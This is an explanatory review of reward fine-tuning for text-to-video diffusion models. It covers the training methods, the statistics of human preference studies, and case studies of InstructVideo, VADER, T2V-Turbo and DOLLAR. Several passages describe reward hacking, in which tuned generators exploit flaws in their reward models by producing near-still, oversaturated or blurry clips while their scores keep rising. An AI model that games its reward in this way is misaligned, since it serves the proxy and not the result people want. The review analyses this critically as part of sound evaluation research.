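# Human evaluation results in published reward fine-tuning of text-to-video diffusion models

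## How text-to-video models are tuned to a reward and how viewers judge the result

A text-to-video diffusion model generates a short video clip from a written prompt. Developers first train this base model on a large collection of captioned videos. Since 2023, many have added a later stage, reward fine-tuning, in which they adjust the base model so that its clips score higher with an automatic judge or better match recorded human preferences. Papers on this stage often report that viewers prefer the tuned model's clips to the base model's.

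Viewers may prefer the tuned model because it follows the prompt better or draws cleaner pictures. It may also produce clips in which less happens, since a model is less likely to deform a hand or lose an object in a nearly still scene. A small lead among a few dozen clips may also be luck. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the models work, how developers tune them, and what viewers see and are asked in a typical study.

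### From noise to a clip

Many recent video models use a form of diffusion known as rectified flow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, set out the training step. A real clip goes into a mixture with random noise:

noisy clip = (1 − t) × clip + t × noise

Here t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). A neural network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the difference between the noise and the clip, called the velocity. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new clip, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and uses the predicted velocity to take small steps until t reaches 0. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, but *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of sampler share one update rule.

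In practice, the network works on a compressed version of the video. The base model in *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) shrinks each frame eightfold in height and width and the sequence fourfold in time, and generates clips of up to five seconds in 40 denoising steps. The early steps determine the overall movement, and the later ones fill in local detail. Because one network produces both, training only for prettier frames can also change the amount of movement.

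A reward model takes a video clip, usually with its prompt, and returns a score used in place of human judgement. Developers commonly train it on pairs of clips that annotators have compared. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that clip A beats clip B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make these chances match the annotators' choices. Liu and colleagues also let annotators declare a tie, and found that the standard formula gave widely different scores to many pairs of clips that annotators had judged equal. They added a term for ties when training VideoReward, which scores visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately.

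Some developers rate individual frames with a reward model made for still images. These scores don't measure what happens between frames, so a video that repeats one attractive frame for five seconds does very well.

Even a reward model built for video only approximates human judgement, and hard training against it exploits the places where the two differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between the objective developers want and the proxy they optimise. Its survey of visual generators lists oversaturated colours, blurry video frames and motionless clips among the results. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while the videos get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation. A higher reward after tuning is therefore not evidence of better video by itself, which is why the human studies matter.

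### Four training routes

The most direct method passes the reward's gradient back through the generation process. The training program generates a clip, scores it, calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would alter the score, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the score. The reward model must be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the pixels produces a calculable change in the score. A person's click on "clip A" can't supply this gradient. The calculation also has to keep intermediate results from the generator and the reward model in memory. Xue and colleagues, who discuss this family of methods under the name ReFL, identify the need for a differentiable reward and the heavy use of graphics memory on video as its main drawbacks.

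Reward-weighted training keeps the ordinary training loss but changes how much each sample counts. In their version, Liu and colleagues multiply the squared velocity error on each clip by the exponential of the clip's reward, so a clip with a reward of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The reward model need not be differentiable, because its score is only a weight. The method derives from a compromise between a high expected reward and a small departure from the base model. It can only emphasise good motion that is already in the training clips.

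Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of clips labelled better and worse, and does without a reward model during training. The program adds noise to both clips and measures how well the model being tuned predicts the velocity for each, compared with a frozen copy of the base model. Write W and L for the tuned model's errors on the winning and losing clips, and W′ and L′ for the frozen copy's errors. The loss is

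−log σ( −(β/2) × [ (W − W′) − (L − L′) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the comparison with the base model counts. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the winner relative to the loser. The labels may come from people or from a reward model that has ranked the clips beforehand, and whatever tilts the labels tilts the model, including the preference for clean slow-motion clips that Wu and colleagues observed in their annotators.

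Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several clips for the same prompt and scores all of them. Each clip's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the denoising steps that led to above-average clips more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on how far one update can go. GRPO does not need the gradient of the reward. Xue and colleagues had to add randomness to the sampler, since a rectified-flow model normally follows a fixed path from a given starting noise. They also gave all the clips of one prompt the same starting noise, after different noises had led to unstable training and reward hacking. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify negligible differences, so that rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 yield the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues point to this as one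 cause of over-optimisation.

These methods can differ considerably in how much they raise a score. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, Xue and colleagues raised an automatic image-preference score from 0.239 to 0.365 with GRPO, 0.357 with reward gradients and 0.241 with DPO. Xue and colleagues developed the GRPO method they tested, and the comparison used only images and no human viewers. The results do suggest that a method's gain in reward should not be taken as its gain with viewers, because the method that raises the reward fastest also has the most opportunity to exploit the reward's weaknesses.

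### How viewers compare clips

In the usual human study, researchers choose a set of prompts and generate one clip per prompt from the base model and one from the tuned model. A viewer sees the two clips side by side, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one or, if allowed, declares a tie. It is good practice to randomise which clip appears on the left. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* and found that 44 relied on automatic scores alone. Among the papers with human evaluations, nearly 70% used side-by-side comparisons, and seventeen used ratings on a three- or five-point scale.

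The same survey found that many papers did not report how many people judged the clips or where those people came from, and that many used fewer than 100 samples per model. Only two papers used agreement between raters to check quality.

The wording of the question matters as much as the number of raters. "Which video do you prefer?" leaves each viewer to decide how to weigh picture, prompt and movement. More specific questionnaires have separate questions on visual quality, fit to the prompt, temporal quality and motion. Zhang and colleagues tested how much training raters on the questions improves agreement, with five raters per pair in each group. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For motion quality, alpha was 0.164 among laboratory recruits who had read only the questions and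 0.321 among recruits who had studied guidelines and examples. Trained crowd workers reached 0.451 on overall video quality but only 0.249 on motion quality, which suggests that people find it harder to agree about motion than about how good a clip looks.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which viewers choose one model's clip, and it depends on what the researchers do with ties. If viewers prefer the tuned model in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the base model in 30 and call 30 a tie, the tuned model's win rate is 40% when ties stay in the total, about 57% when they are dropped and 55% when each counts as half a win.

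| Treatment of ties | Win rate of the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Ties stay in the total but count for neither model | 40% |
| Each tie counts as half a win for each model | 55% |
| Ties drop out of the total | 57% |

Huang, He and colleagues (2023) count a tie as half a win for each side when they check *VBench*, a widely used set of automatic tests for video generators, against human choices. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend Rao and Kupper's statistical model, which estimates both the strength of each generator and the raters' readiness to call a tie. For the invented numbers above, it gives the tuned model about a 55.5% chance of winning if ties were impossible. With two models, the choice of method changes little as long as the paper gives the number of wins, ties and losses. Reporting only that "57% preferred our model" would hide the fact that most viewers in this example either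 saw no difference or liked the base model better.

### Four properties of a moving picture

Papers on video generation use "motion" and "consistency" loosely, and a study that confuses the two can rate a model higher for producing less motion. Motion amount is how much moves in a clip and how far. Motion quality is a judgement of how well things move. Temporal consistency is how stable objects and scenes stay from frame to frame. A temporal artefact is a fault visible across frames, such as flicker, colour jitter, or an object that deforms or vanishes.

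| Clip | Motion amount | Temporal consistency | Temporal artefacts | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: one frame repeated | None | Perfect | None | Nothing to judge |
| Smooth and slow | Small | High | Few or none | Usually high |
| Fast and flickering | Large | Low | Many | Low, or disputed if the steps are lifelike |

A frozen clip completely fails a prompt that asks for a dance, yet no moving clip can beat it on consistency. For temporal quality, Zhang and colleagues ask raters to choose the clip with better consistency and less flicker, so an honest rater must choose the frozen one. For motion quality, they ask which clip's movement is more natural, smooth and physically plausible, but they also tell raters to consider whether there is enough movement. A rater comparing a slow dance with a fast one therefore has to judge both the quality and the amount of movement in a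 single answer, and readers cannot tell from the published win rate which of the two decided it. A separate question about the amount of motion, like the one Wu and colleagues asked viewers, avoids this problem.

Reward models can also wrongly favor frozen clips. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated videos, made a still version of each by repeating one frame, and used two reward models to compare the still version with the original. VisionReward, which was trained on human preferences, favored the still version in about 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame was repeated. VideoReward favored it in 18% to 20%. The choice of reward model therefore affects whether a generator can raise its score by producing still videos.

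### VBench's measures of motion

VBench is the tool researchers use most often to check motion automatically, and two of its scores matter here. The first, dynamic degree, is the percentage of a model's clips that VBench classifies as not static. To classify a clip, VBench runs RAFT, a program that estimates how far each point in the picture moves between one frame and the next. It then averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object in a still landscape counts, and uses the result to decide whether the clip is static.

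VBench's dynamic degree is the share of clips whose motion exceeds a threshold, not their average speed. If tuning halves the speed of every clip but leaves them all above the threshold, the score does not change. Camera movement counts as motion just as a dancer's movement does, and so does the jerking or warping of an object. A steady score therefore rules out a growing share of near-still clips but is only weak evidence against subtler losses. VisionReward also has a dimension called dynamic degree, but it is scored by a trained model on a different scale. Wu and colleagues report 84.16 from VBench and 0.680 from VisionReward for the same base model on the same prompts, so a dynamic degree figure is hard to interpret without its source.

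The second score, motion smoothness, works by removing and rebuilding frames. VBench drops every odd-numbered frame, and a frame-interpolation model, which guesses the picture between two neighbours, fills the gaps. VBench then takes the mean absolute difference between the rebuilt and the original frames, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and converts it:

smoothness = (255 − mean difference) / 255

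A frame guessed from its neighbours differs little from the real frame when movement is smooth, and a lot when it is jerky. In a nearly still clip the neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the guess is almost perfect and the score is close to 100%, whatever the picture quality. Huang and colleagues added dynamic degree because a completely static video can score well on their other temporal measures.

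Their own results show the pattern:

| Model | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideo | 96.47% | 42.22% |
| LaVie | 96.38% | 49.72% |
| ModelScope | 95.79% | 66.39% |
| VideoCrafter | 91.79% | 89.72% |

The four models rank in exactly the opposite order on smoothness and dynamic degree. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the way the score is calculated would lead one to expect an inverse relationship. The scale also compresses large differences in error into small differences in score. CogVideo and VideoCrafter are less than five points apart, but their average errors are about 9 and 21 brightness levels, respectively. *Generating, Fast and Slow* (2025), a paper on generating long videos, reports uniformly high VBench smoothness for its own model and much clearer differences between methods with a measure based on RAFT. The paper attributes this to the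 interpolation model following coarser movement and missing finer faults.

VBench's score for temporal flickering has a different limit. It compares neighbouring frames only in static scenes, after a filter has removed clips with visible movement, because ordinary motion would otherwise register as flicker. The filter would therefore exclude the fast, flickering dancer. Huang and colleagues defend the restriction with human judgements, in which their four models kept nearly the same ranking for flicker whether the clips were still or lively. That supports the comparison of those models, but it is weaker evidence about a tuned model that may have acquired a fault only in fast scenes. Dynamic degree and motion smoothness both remain in use, for example in the video-editing paper *Preserve, Reveal, Expand* (2026). They are informative mainly as a pair, because if smoothness rises while dynamic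 degree falls, the model may simply be generating less motion.

### Chance and the number of comparisons

A win rate from a sample of prompts is an estimate, and a 95% interval gives the range of true values that fit it reasonably well. For a win rate p over n independent comparisons, the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a tuned model wins 55% of 128 comparisons, the standard error is 0.044 and the 95% margin of error is 0.086, so the interval runs from about 46% to 64%. The 50% mark, which represents equal quality, is well inside that interval. With 128 comparisons and no ties, the tuned model needs 75 wins, or 58.6%, for the lower end of the interval to exceed 50%. Establishing a true lead of 55% to 45% takes roughly 380 comparisons. In a study of 50 clips, even a 60% win rate gives an interval of 46% to 74%.

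Researchers often have several people judge each pair of videos and then report the total number of ratings. Ratings of the same pair are not independent. If five raters judge a pair in which the base model happened to give a dancer a third arm, their votes all reflect that one chance error. Adding raters reduces the noise in the verdict on that pair, but it provides no information about how the two models would compare on a new prompt.

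A standard correction for correlated ratings divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of raters per pair and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five raters on each of 128 pairs give 640 ratings. An interval around 55% that treats these as independent runs from 51% to 59%, and appears to show a success because it excludes 50%. If ρ is 0.3, close to the agreement of 0.297 that Zhang and colleagues found among crowd workers on overall preference, the 640 ratings carry about as much information as 291 independent ones. The interval then widens to between 49% and 61%, which again includes 50%. If the raters agreed perfectly, the 640 ratings would carry only as much information as 128 independent ones.

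The same reasoning applies when a study generates several clips from one prompt, or when two or three people judge every pair, since their individual tastes then affect all the results. The remedy is to average the votes within each prompt and calculate the interval across prompts, but papers seldom publish the data this requires. Without that data, readers can use the number of prompts as a cautious estimate of the sample size and the number of ratings as an optimistic one.

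### Checks and verdicts

Three checks apply to each reported gain in human preference: motion amount, temporal artefacts and sample size. The best evidence on motion amount is a separate question to viewers about how much moves, followed by dynamic degree scores for both the base and the tuned model. For temporal artefacts, the best evidence is a question to viewers about flicker, deformation or vanishing objects. Automatic consistency scores are a weaker substitute and need a motion measure beside them. The sample is large enough if the confidence interval around the win rate stays above 50% after accounting for ties and repeated ratings. Automatic scores can inform the first two checks, but they cannot replace human preference.

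A gain survives if it is larger than chance would explain and the tuned model shows neither less motion nor more temporal artefacts. It survives in part if it is larger than chance would explain but the evidence on motion and artefacts is favourable but incomplete or mixed. This happens, for instance, when motion holds steady but nobody checked for artefacts, or when the gain appears on one base model and not on another. A gain fails if the interval around the win rate includes 50%, or if viewers' preference comes with a clear loss of motion or a clear increase in artefacts. When motion falls, the win rate alone cannot show that the video improved as a whole, although the loss does not prove that viewers chose the tuned clips because they moved less.

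The last verdict is that there is not enough information to decide. It applies when a paper gives a win rate without the number of comparisons, or measures neither motion nor artefacts, no matter how large the reported preference is.

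## InstructVideo: two annotators and a single question about quality

In *InstructVideo*, published in December 2023, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reported one of the first attempts at reward fine-tuning for a text-to-video model. They had no reward model for video and considered it too expensive to collect the human judgements needed to train one, so they used a reward model for still images, assuming that people would like the same things in a video frame as in a picture.

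The base model was ModelScopeT2V, which generates clips of 16 frames at 256 × 256 pixels. It has 1.7 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of which deal with time (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *ModelScope Text-to-Video Technical Report*). The reward model was HPSv2. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) made it by further training CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, on 645,090 comparisons between still images, so its annotators never judged motion. They ranked four images at a time for the same prompt, weighing attractiveness against fit to the text, and only one person ranked each group. In a separate test set with ten annotators per group, agreement was 93.1% when one image generator was far better than the other, but only 65.2% between two versions of Stable Diffusion. The training labels are therefore probably least reliable for images of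 similar quality, which a base model and its lightly tuned copy will often produce.

### Regenerating real clips

Tuning a model on clips generated from text alone requires running the whole denoising process for every clip. Yuan and colleagues shortened this process by starting from real footage. They took about 20 captioned clips for each of 45 animal species from the base model's training data, without filtering them for quality. The training program compresses each clip, adds noise up to a level of 0.6, and has the model remove the noise in 12 steps instead of the usual 20. HPSv2 scores frames from the regenerated clip, and the gradient of that score passes back through the last denoising step only. It updates a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) that amount to about 0.1% of the model. After training, the tuned model generates clips from pure noise, as the base model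 does.

Tuning starts from a partly noised clip, which still contains the rough layout and movement of the original. It therefore skips the earliest denoising steps, which largely determine how much moves. But the added weights are active at every step when the model generates a video from scratch, so tuning can still change the amount of movement, and nothing in the procedure holds it constant.

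### Four frames out of sixteen

In their first experiments, Yuan and colleagues scored every frame, and the motion became less continuous. HPSv2 scores each frame separately, so fine-tuning can push a frame towards its own best-looking version even if neighbouring frames change differently. They attribute the problem to reward signals that are too dense or too strong. They add that the weights for picture and movement are intertwined, so damage to the movement often spoils the individual frames too.

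Their first remedy was to score fewer frames. The program divides the clip into four segments of four frames and picks one frame at random from each. A plain average of the four scores still produced twitching shapes and colour jitter, so they also reduced the weight of frames far from the middle:

weight = exp( −λ × distance from the middle frame )

With their setting of λ = 1, the weight falls to 0.37 one frame away from the middle and to 0.05 three frames away. Averaged over the random choice of frames, the four segments contribute as follows:

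| Frames | Average share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.5% |
| 5–8 | 26% |
| 9–12 | 72% |
| 13–16 | 1.3% |

In effect, HPSv2 scores one or two frames near the middle of the clip, and the other frames depend largely on what the base model had already learned about movement. The choice of λ matters a good deal. At λ = 0.5, the reward dropped sharply during training, and the clips were worse by the time it recovered. At λ = 2, the reward signal was weak. Using only the middle frame made training slow.

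The published supplement to *InstructVideo* (2024) shows that without either safeguard, the reward rises faster at first, then falls and doesn't recover. The example clips, including a goose and a butterfly fish, also look worse. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards prevent a collapse, but much weaker evidence that they bring twitching and jitter back down to the base model's level, because the comparison relies on reward curves and a few selected clips rather than viewers' judgments.

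### The votes of two people

Yuan and colleagues recruited two participants with research experience in generative models to compare pairs of clips for 100 prompts: 60 about the animals used in training, 20 about six new species and 20 about other subjects. For each pair, the participants chose the better clip or declared a tie, once for quality and once for alignment with the text.

Yuan and colleagues compared InstructVideo with the base model and with DRaFT, another reward-gradient method, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They used the version of DRaFT that keeps only the last step, and gave it the same frame sampling and weighting as their own method. The main remaining difference was whether training started from pure noise or from a partly noised real clip.

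All the published percentages are multiples of 0.5, which fits 200 judgements, two for each prompt. On that count, InstructVideo would have 151 wins, 31 ties and 18 losses against the base model on quality. Excluding ties, it won 89.3% of 169 comparisons. If all 169 were independent, the 95% interval would run from 85% to 94%.

The two annotators' judgments are not independent, since both people judged the same pairs. Counting prompts instead of judgments halves the sample, to the equivalent of 84.5 decided prompts, and widens the interval to 83–96%. The last column of the table applies the same correction throughout.

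| Comparison | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate without ties | 95% interval, prompt as unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, against the base model | 75.5% | 15.5% | 9.0% | 89.3% | 83–96% |
| Alignment, against the base model | 28.5% | 57.0% | 14.5% | 66.3% | 52–80% |
| Quality, against DRaFT | 76.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 84.9% | 78–92% |
| Alignment, against DRaFT | 30.0% | 51.5% | 18.5% | 61.9% | 48–76% |

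The lead on quality is far too large to come from a lucky choice of prompts. However the votes were distributed, both participants must have preferred InstructVideo on at least 51 of the 100 prompts, and the base model can have received a vote on at most 18. The lead on alignment is less certain. It only just clears 50% against the base model and does not clear it against DRaFT, and more than half of the judgements in each comparison were ties.

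InstructVideo beat DRaFT by almost as wide a margin as it beat the base model, although DRaFT had also raised the HPSv2 score on the training animals, from 0.2506 to 0.2584. InstructVideo raised it to 0.2717. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two win rates suggest that DRaFT would beat the base model in only about 60% of decided comparisons. This is a rough inference, since the participants never compared DRaFT with the base model.

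The intervals account for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the choice of viewers, and two researchers in the field may notice different things from the general public. Zhang and colleagues found that laboratory recruits who had read only the questions ranked five video generators differently from trained crowd workers, and that guidelines and examples removed the difference. Neither the 2023 paper nor the published supplement reports how often the two participants agreed, whether they knew which model had made which clip, or how many denoising steps the base model used for the study. The number of steps matters because the base model's HPSv2 score rises from 0.2506 to 0.2542 with 50 steps instead of 20.

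Even if the clips were unlabelled, the participants may have been able to tell which model made each one. The base model had learned to reproduce the watermarks in its training footage, and Yuan and colleagues report that these faded during tuning. A watermark is a good reason to prefer the other clip, but it is also a clue that the base model made the clip it appears in. The published totals don't show how many of the 151 wins were partly due to watermarks.

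The study also pools the results from its three groups of prompts. The gain in HPSv2 score was 0.0211 on the training animals, 0.0143 on new animals and 0.0125 on other subjects, so the viewers' preference may also have been weaker on unfamiliar subjects. Because 60% of the prompts were about the training animals, there could be a fairly large difference between the groups that the overall figure doesn't show.

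### What "quality" included

Participants gave a single answer about quality, which the appendix defines as covering overall visual quality, general aesthetic preferences ("such as pleasing visuals, texture and details"), and "smoothness and consistency in terms of structural and color transitions within the video".

Suppose the base model shows a dog trotting across a lawn, with blurred fur and a slight flicker. In one tuned clip, the dog is sharp and steady but stands almost still. This clip wins on every part of the definition, and the vote doesn't record the loss of motion. Another tuned clip keeps the trot and draws the dog well, but its legs twitch more than before. It may well win too, if the viewer cares more about texture than about smooth transitions. Both count as wins for quality, so the total of 151 is compatible with less motion, more artefacts, or neither.

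The alignment question comes closer to testing motion, because participants had to consider whether the clip showed the entities, attributes, relationships and "motions" described in the prompt. If tuning had regularly removed a requested action, InstructVideo should have done worse on this question. It did not, which is mildly reassuring. But a single answer covered all four things, and the paper's example prompts include "Close up of llama in autumn" and "Great tit in bird feeder", which a nearly motionless clip satisfies.

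### The claim about motion

Yuan and colleagues write that the improvements came "without compromising motion fluidity". They support this with example clips, including a walking cat and a swimming fish with clearer outlines than in the base model's versions. Selected examples can show that the tuned model is capable of good movement, but not how often it produces it. Movement can also be fluid when there is very little of it, as when a cat takes only one slow step.

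One example in InstructVideo shows how motion might be lost. In the base model's clip of a walking bobtail dog, sudden movement blurs one frame, and the blur disappears as tuning proceeds. A model can remove such blur by drawing the moving dog sharply or by moving it less, and a reward that scores frames individually can't distinguish the two.

The published supplement adds automatic scores across all the evaluation prompts:

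| Model | HPSv2 reward | Similarity to the text (CLIPSIM) | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2513 | 0.2961 | 0.9395 |
| DRaFT | 0.2591 | 0.3024 | 0.9624 |
| InstructVideo, 17,000 steps | 0.2675 | 0.3020 | 0.9780 |
| InstructVideo, 20,000 steps | 0.2707 | 0.2998 | 0.9848 |

The consistency measure comes from *Structure and Content-Guided Video Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2023). CLIP converts each frame into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the lists for consecutive frames. A frozen video scores exactly 1. The base model falls short of that by 0.0605 and the tuned model by 0.0152, so fine-tuning removed about three quarters of the frame-to-frame change that CLIP measures. Some of that change was surely unwanted flicker and deformation, but the rest may have been movement, and the score can't separate them.

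Later work gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) found strong negative correlations between the amount of change in generated clips and their scores for smoothness, subject consistency and background consistency. In *MotiF* (2024), a paper on animating still images, a static video used as a baseline beat the real models on most automatic measures. The main exceptions were dynamic degree and camera motion. Neither the 2023 paper nor the supplement to *InstructVideo* reports dynamic degree, or any other measure of the amount of motion, alongside the rise in consistency.

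### Stopping at 20,000 steps

Yuan and colleagues warn that training beyond 20,000 steps can make the videos look worse even as the reward continues to rise. They list this over-optimisation as a limitation of the method and suggest that a reward model built for video might do better. The participants' verdict applies to one stopping point, so it may not hold if the same model is tuned for longer.

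The supplement's figures leave some doubt about whether 20,000 steps was already too many. Over the last 3,000 steps, the reward and the consistency score rose, while similarity to the text (CLIPSIM) fell from 0.3020 to 0.2998. Yuan and colleagues conclude that CLIPSIM does not track human preference. The reward may also have begun to diverge from what viewers want. Having viewers compare clips from the two checkpoints would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the supplement gives only the automatic scores.

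### Verdict

There is too little information to decide whether the gain passes the checks. Two experienced viewers clearly preferred the tuned clips on a broad definition of quality, and chance in the choice of prompts does not explain their preference. But the study did not measure the amount of motion, and its only evidence on artefacts is one part of a combined question and a score that favours still clips. Yuan and colleagues announced the release of their code and models with the 2024 version, so researchers could still fill the gap. Running both models on the same 100 prompts and asking viewers separately about movement and flicker would be a small study by current standards.

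## VADER, T2V-Turbo and DOLLAR: reward gradients judged by viewers

Three more methods from 2024, VADER, T2V-Turbo and DOLLAR, pass reward gradients into video generators. Human viewers judged clips from all three, and the DOLLAR study included a question about motion. T2V-Turbo and DOLLAR also train the generator to make a clip in about four denoising steps instead of 50. Using fewer steps can change sharpness and movement even without a reward, so viewers who compare such a model with its base model are judging the effects of the reward and the reduced steps together.

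### Where the reward enters training

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) presents VADER, which samples videos in the ordinary way, starting from pure noise and a prompt and running every denoising step. It then scores a random selection of frames and passes the gradient back through only one step. Unlike InstructVideo, it needs no real footage. The group tuned the text-to-video models VideoCrafter, Open-Sora 1.2 and ModelScope, the last of which was also InstructVideo's base model.

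Most of VADER's rewards score single frames. They include a predictor of aesthetic ratings and two models of human preferences between images, HPSv2 and PickScore. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards could make all the frames identical or break the continuity between them. They report that this didn't happen and credit the base model's original training, but they give no measurement. Yuan and colleagues had already seen motion become less continuous when they scored every frame with HPSv2.

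Rewarding the whole clip doesn't guarantee better movement either. VADER can also use an action classifier, which scores how likely the full video is to show a given action. For "A person eating donuts", the classifier had often misclassified the base model's clips as baking cookies. Tuning made the face clearer and put sprinkles on the donut, so the reward rose at least partly because the food looked different.

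*T2V-Turbo* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combined rewards with consistency distillation, which trains a network to skip most of the denoising. The training program adds noise to a real clip, and the base model removes part of it, which gives two points on the same path from noise to clip. A student network, which starts as a copy of the base model, predicts the finished clip from each point, and training reduces the difference between the two predictions. Once the predictions match along the whole path, the student can turn noise into a usable clip in four to eight steps.

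Every training step therefore already produces a predicted clip, and the program scores it on the spot:

loss = consistency loss − a × image reward − b × video reward

The gradient passes through only one generation step, which saves a lot of memory. The image reward is HPSv2.1, applied to six random frames out of 16. The video reward is InternVideo2 for the student distilled from VideoCrafter2 and ViCLIP for the student distilled from ModelScope. Both video rewards are general models of how well a video matches a text, and neither was trained on people's choices between clips.

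Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DOLLAR*, started from a video model that was trained on internal data and makes 128-frame clips in 50 steps. They trained a four-step student with consistency distillation and variational score distillation, which pulls the distribution of the student's clips towards the base model's. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the method, the student is 15.6 times faster than the base model.

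DOLLAR uses either HPSv2 or PickScore as its reward. Passing the gradient of either back through 64 frames takes about 48 GB of graphics memory, so Ding and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict the same score from the compressed video. It has about 763,000 parameters, compared with 633 million for HPSv2, and supplies the student's reward gradient throughout the distillation.

### What viewers saw and answered

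| | VADER | T2V-Turbo | DOLLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival clips | Base model | Base model at 50 steps; four-step student without reward | Base model at 50 steps; four-step student without reward; others |
| Questions | Quality; match to the text | Visual appeal; fit to the text; overall preference | Visual quality; fit to the text; motion; general preference |
| Size | 100 responses per comparison | 700 prompts | Random pairs from 946 prompts, five clips each |
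| Ties | None in the results | Not stated | Dropped |

Prabhudesai and colleagues recruited viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them a clip from ModelScope beside one from VADER, tuned with a human-preference reward for images. Viewers chose VADER's clip in 79% of comparisons on quality and 61% of those on how well the clip matched the text. The two models' shares add up to 100%, so either viewers could not pick a tie or the results leave ties out.

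With 100 independent responses, the 95% intervals are 71–87% for quality and 51–71% for text alignment. The July 2024 paper doesn't give the number of prompts or people. If the responses came from only 20 prompts, the cautious intervals would be 61–97% and 40–82%. The second interval includes 50%, so only the lead on quality would hold. InstructVideo, with the same base model and a similar reward, also gained more on quality than on alignment.

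Li and colleagues ran a much larger study, also on Mechanical Turk, with workers from five English-speaking countries. They used all 700 prompts of EvalCrafter, a benchmark based on requests from real users. They asked three questions about each pair of videos, without mentioning movement: "Which video is more visually appealing?", "Which video better fits the text description?" and "Which video do you prefer given the prompt?"

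Viewers preferred the four-step clips to the base models' 50-step clips, and preferred the eight-step clips by a wider margin. The percentages appear only in a chart. In the May 2024 version, neither the main text nor the appendix on the human study states how many people judged each pair or how ties were counted. The two also differ on which clips from ModelScope's student model were judged. The main text lists four-step and eight-step clips, while the appendix lists two-step and four-step clips.

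DOLLAR's study is the only one of the three with a question on motion, but that single question doesn't separate the amount of motion from its quality. Ding and colleagues ran six comparisons, shuffled which clip appeared on the left, and showed all clips at the same small size of 192 × 320 pixels. Viewers could call a pair equal, but the published win rates exclude those answers. The supplement doesn't give the number of raters or ratings.

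When DOLLAR used PickScore as the reward, viewers rated the student below the base model on fit to the text, motion and general preference. But the student scored higher on VBench, with a total of 82.37 against 80.25 for the base model, and 77.90 against 73.71 on the part that measures fit to the text. Ding and colleagues suggest that people reject clips with distorted shapes or unnatural movement, while VBench scores depend more on colour, lighting and picture quality.

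### Separating the reward from the faster sampler

T2V-Turbo and DOLLAR also use distillation to reduce the number of denoising steps, so comparing them with their base models doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. DOLLAR's poor result with PickScore may be due to the reward, the distillation or both. VADER avoids this problem because its tuning doesn't change the number of steps.

Comparing two students that take the same number of steps, one trained with the reward and one without, isolates the reward's effect. The T2V-Turbo and DOLLAR papers both made this comparison with human viewers. Li and colleagues compared four-step T2V-Turbo with a four-step student distilled from the same base model on the same data, and report that viewers preferred T2V-Turbo by a significant margin. Ding and colleagues compared two DOLLAR students, both distilled using only variational score distillation,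 one tuned with HPSv2 and the other without a reward.

A student distilled without a reward can be a weak baseline, because cutting the steps lowers quality. On VBench, VideoCrafter2 has a total score of 80.44, its student without rewards has 73.97, and its student with rewards has 81.01. Viewers may therefore have liked the rewarded students largely because the rewards restored quality lost in distillation. T2V-Turbo's win over the 50-step base model makes it less likely that this was the rewards' only effect. Neither group tuned the base model with the same rewards at its full 50 steps, which would show what the rewards add without distillation.

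VBench's dynamic degree, the share of clips that are not static, shows why the separation matters for motion. These are T2V-Turbo's figures:

| Model | From VideoCrafter2 | From ModelScope |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 50 steps | 42.50% | 66.39% |
| Four steps, no reward | 42.50% | 46.11% |
| Four steps, image reward only | 47.50% | 38.33% |
| Four steps, video reward only | 25.00% | 55.00% |
| Four steps, both rewards | 49.17% | 66.39% |

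Distillation alone removed about 20 points of motion from ModelScope's student, and the two rewards together restored all of it. On its own, the image reward raised motion slightly in one student and lowered it in the other, and the video reward did the reverse. Replacing ViCLIP with InternVideo2 as the video reward lowered motion in ModelScope's student from 66.39% to 52.22%. The good result for the final models therefore may not hold for another base model or another pair of rewards.

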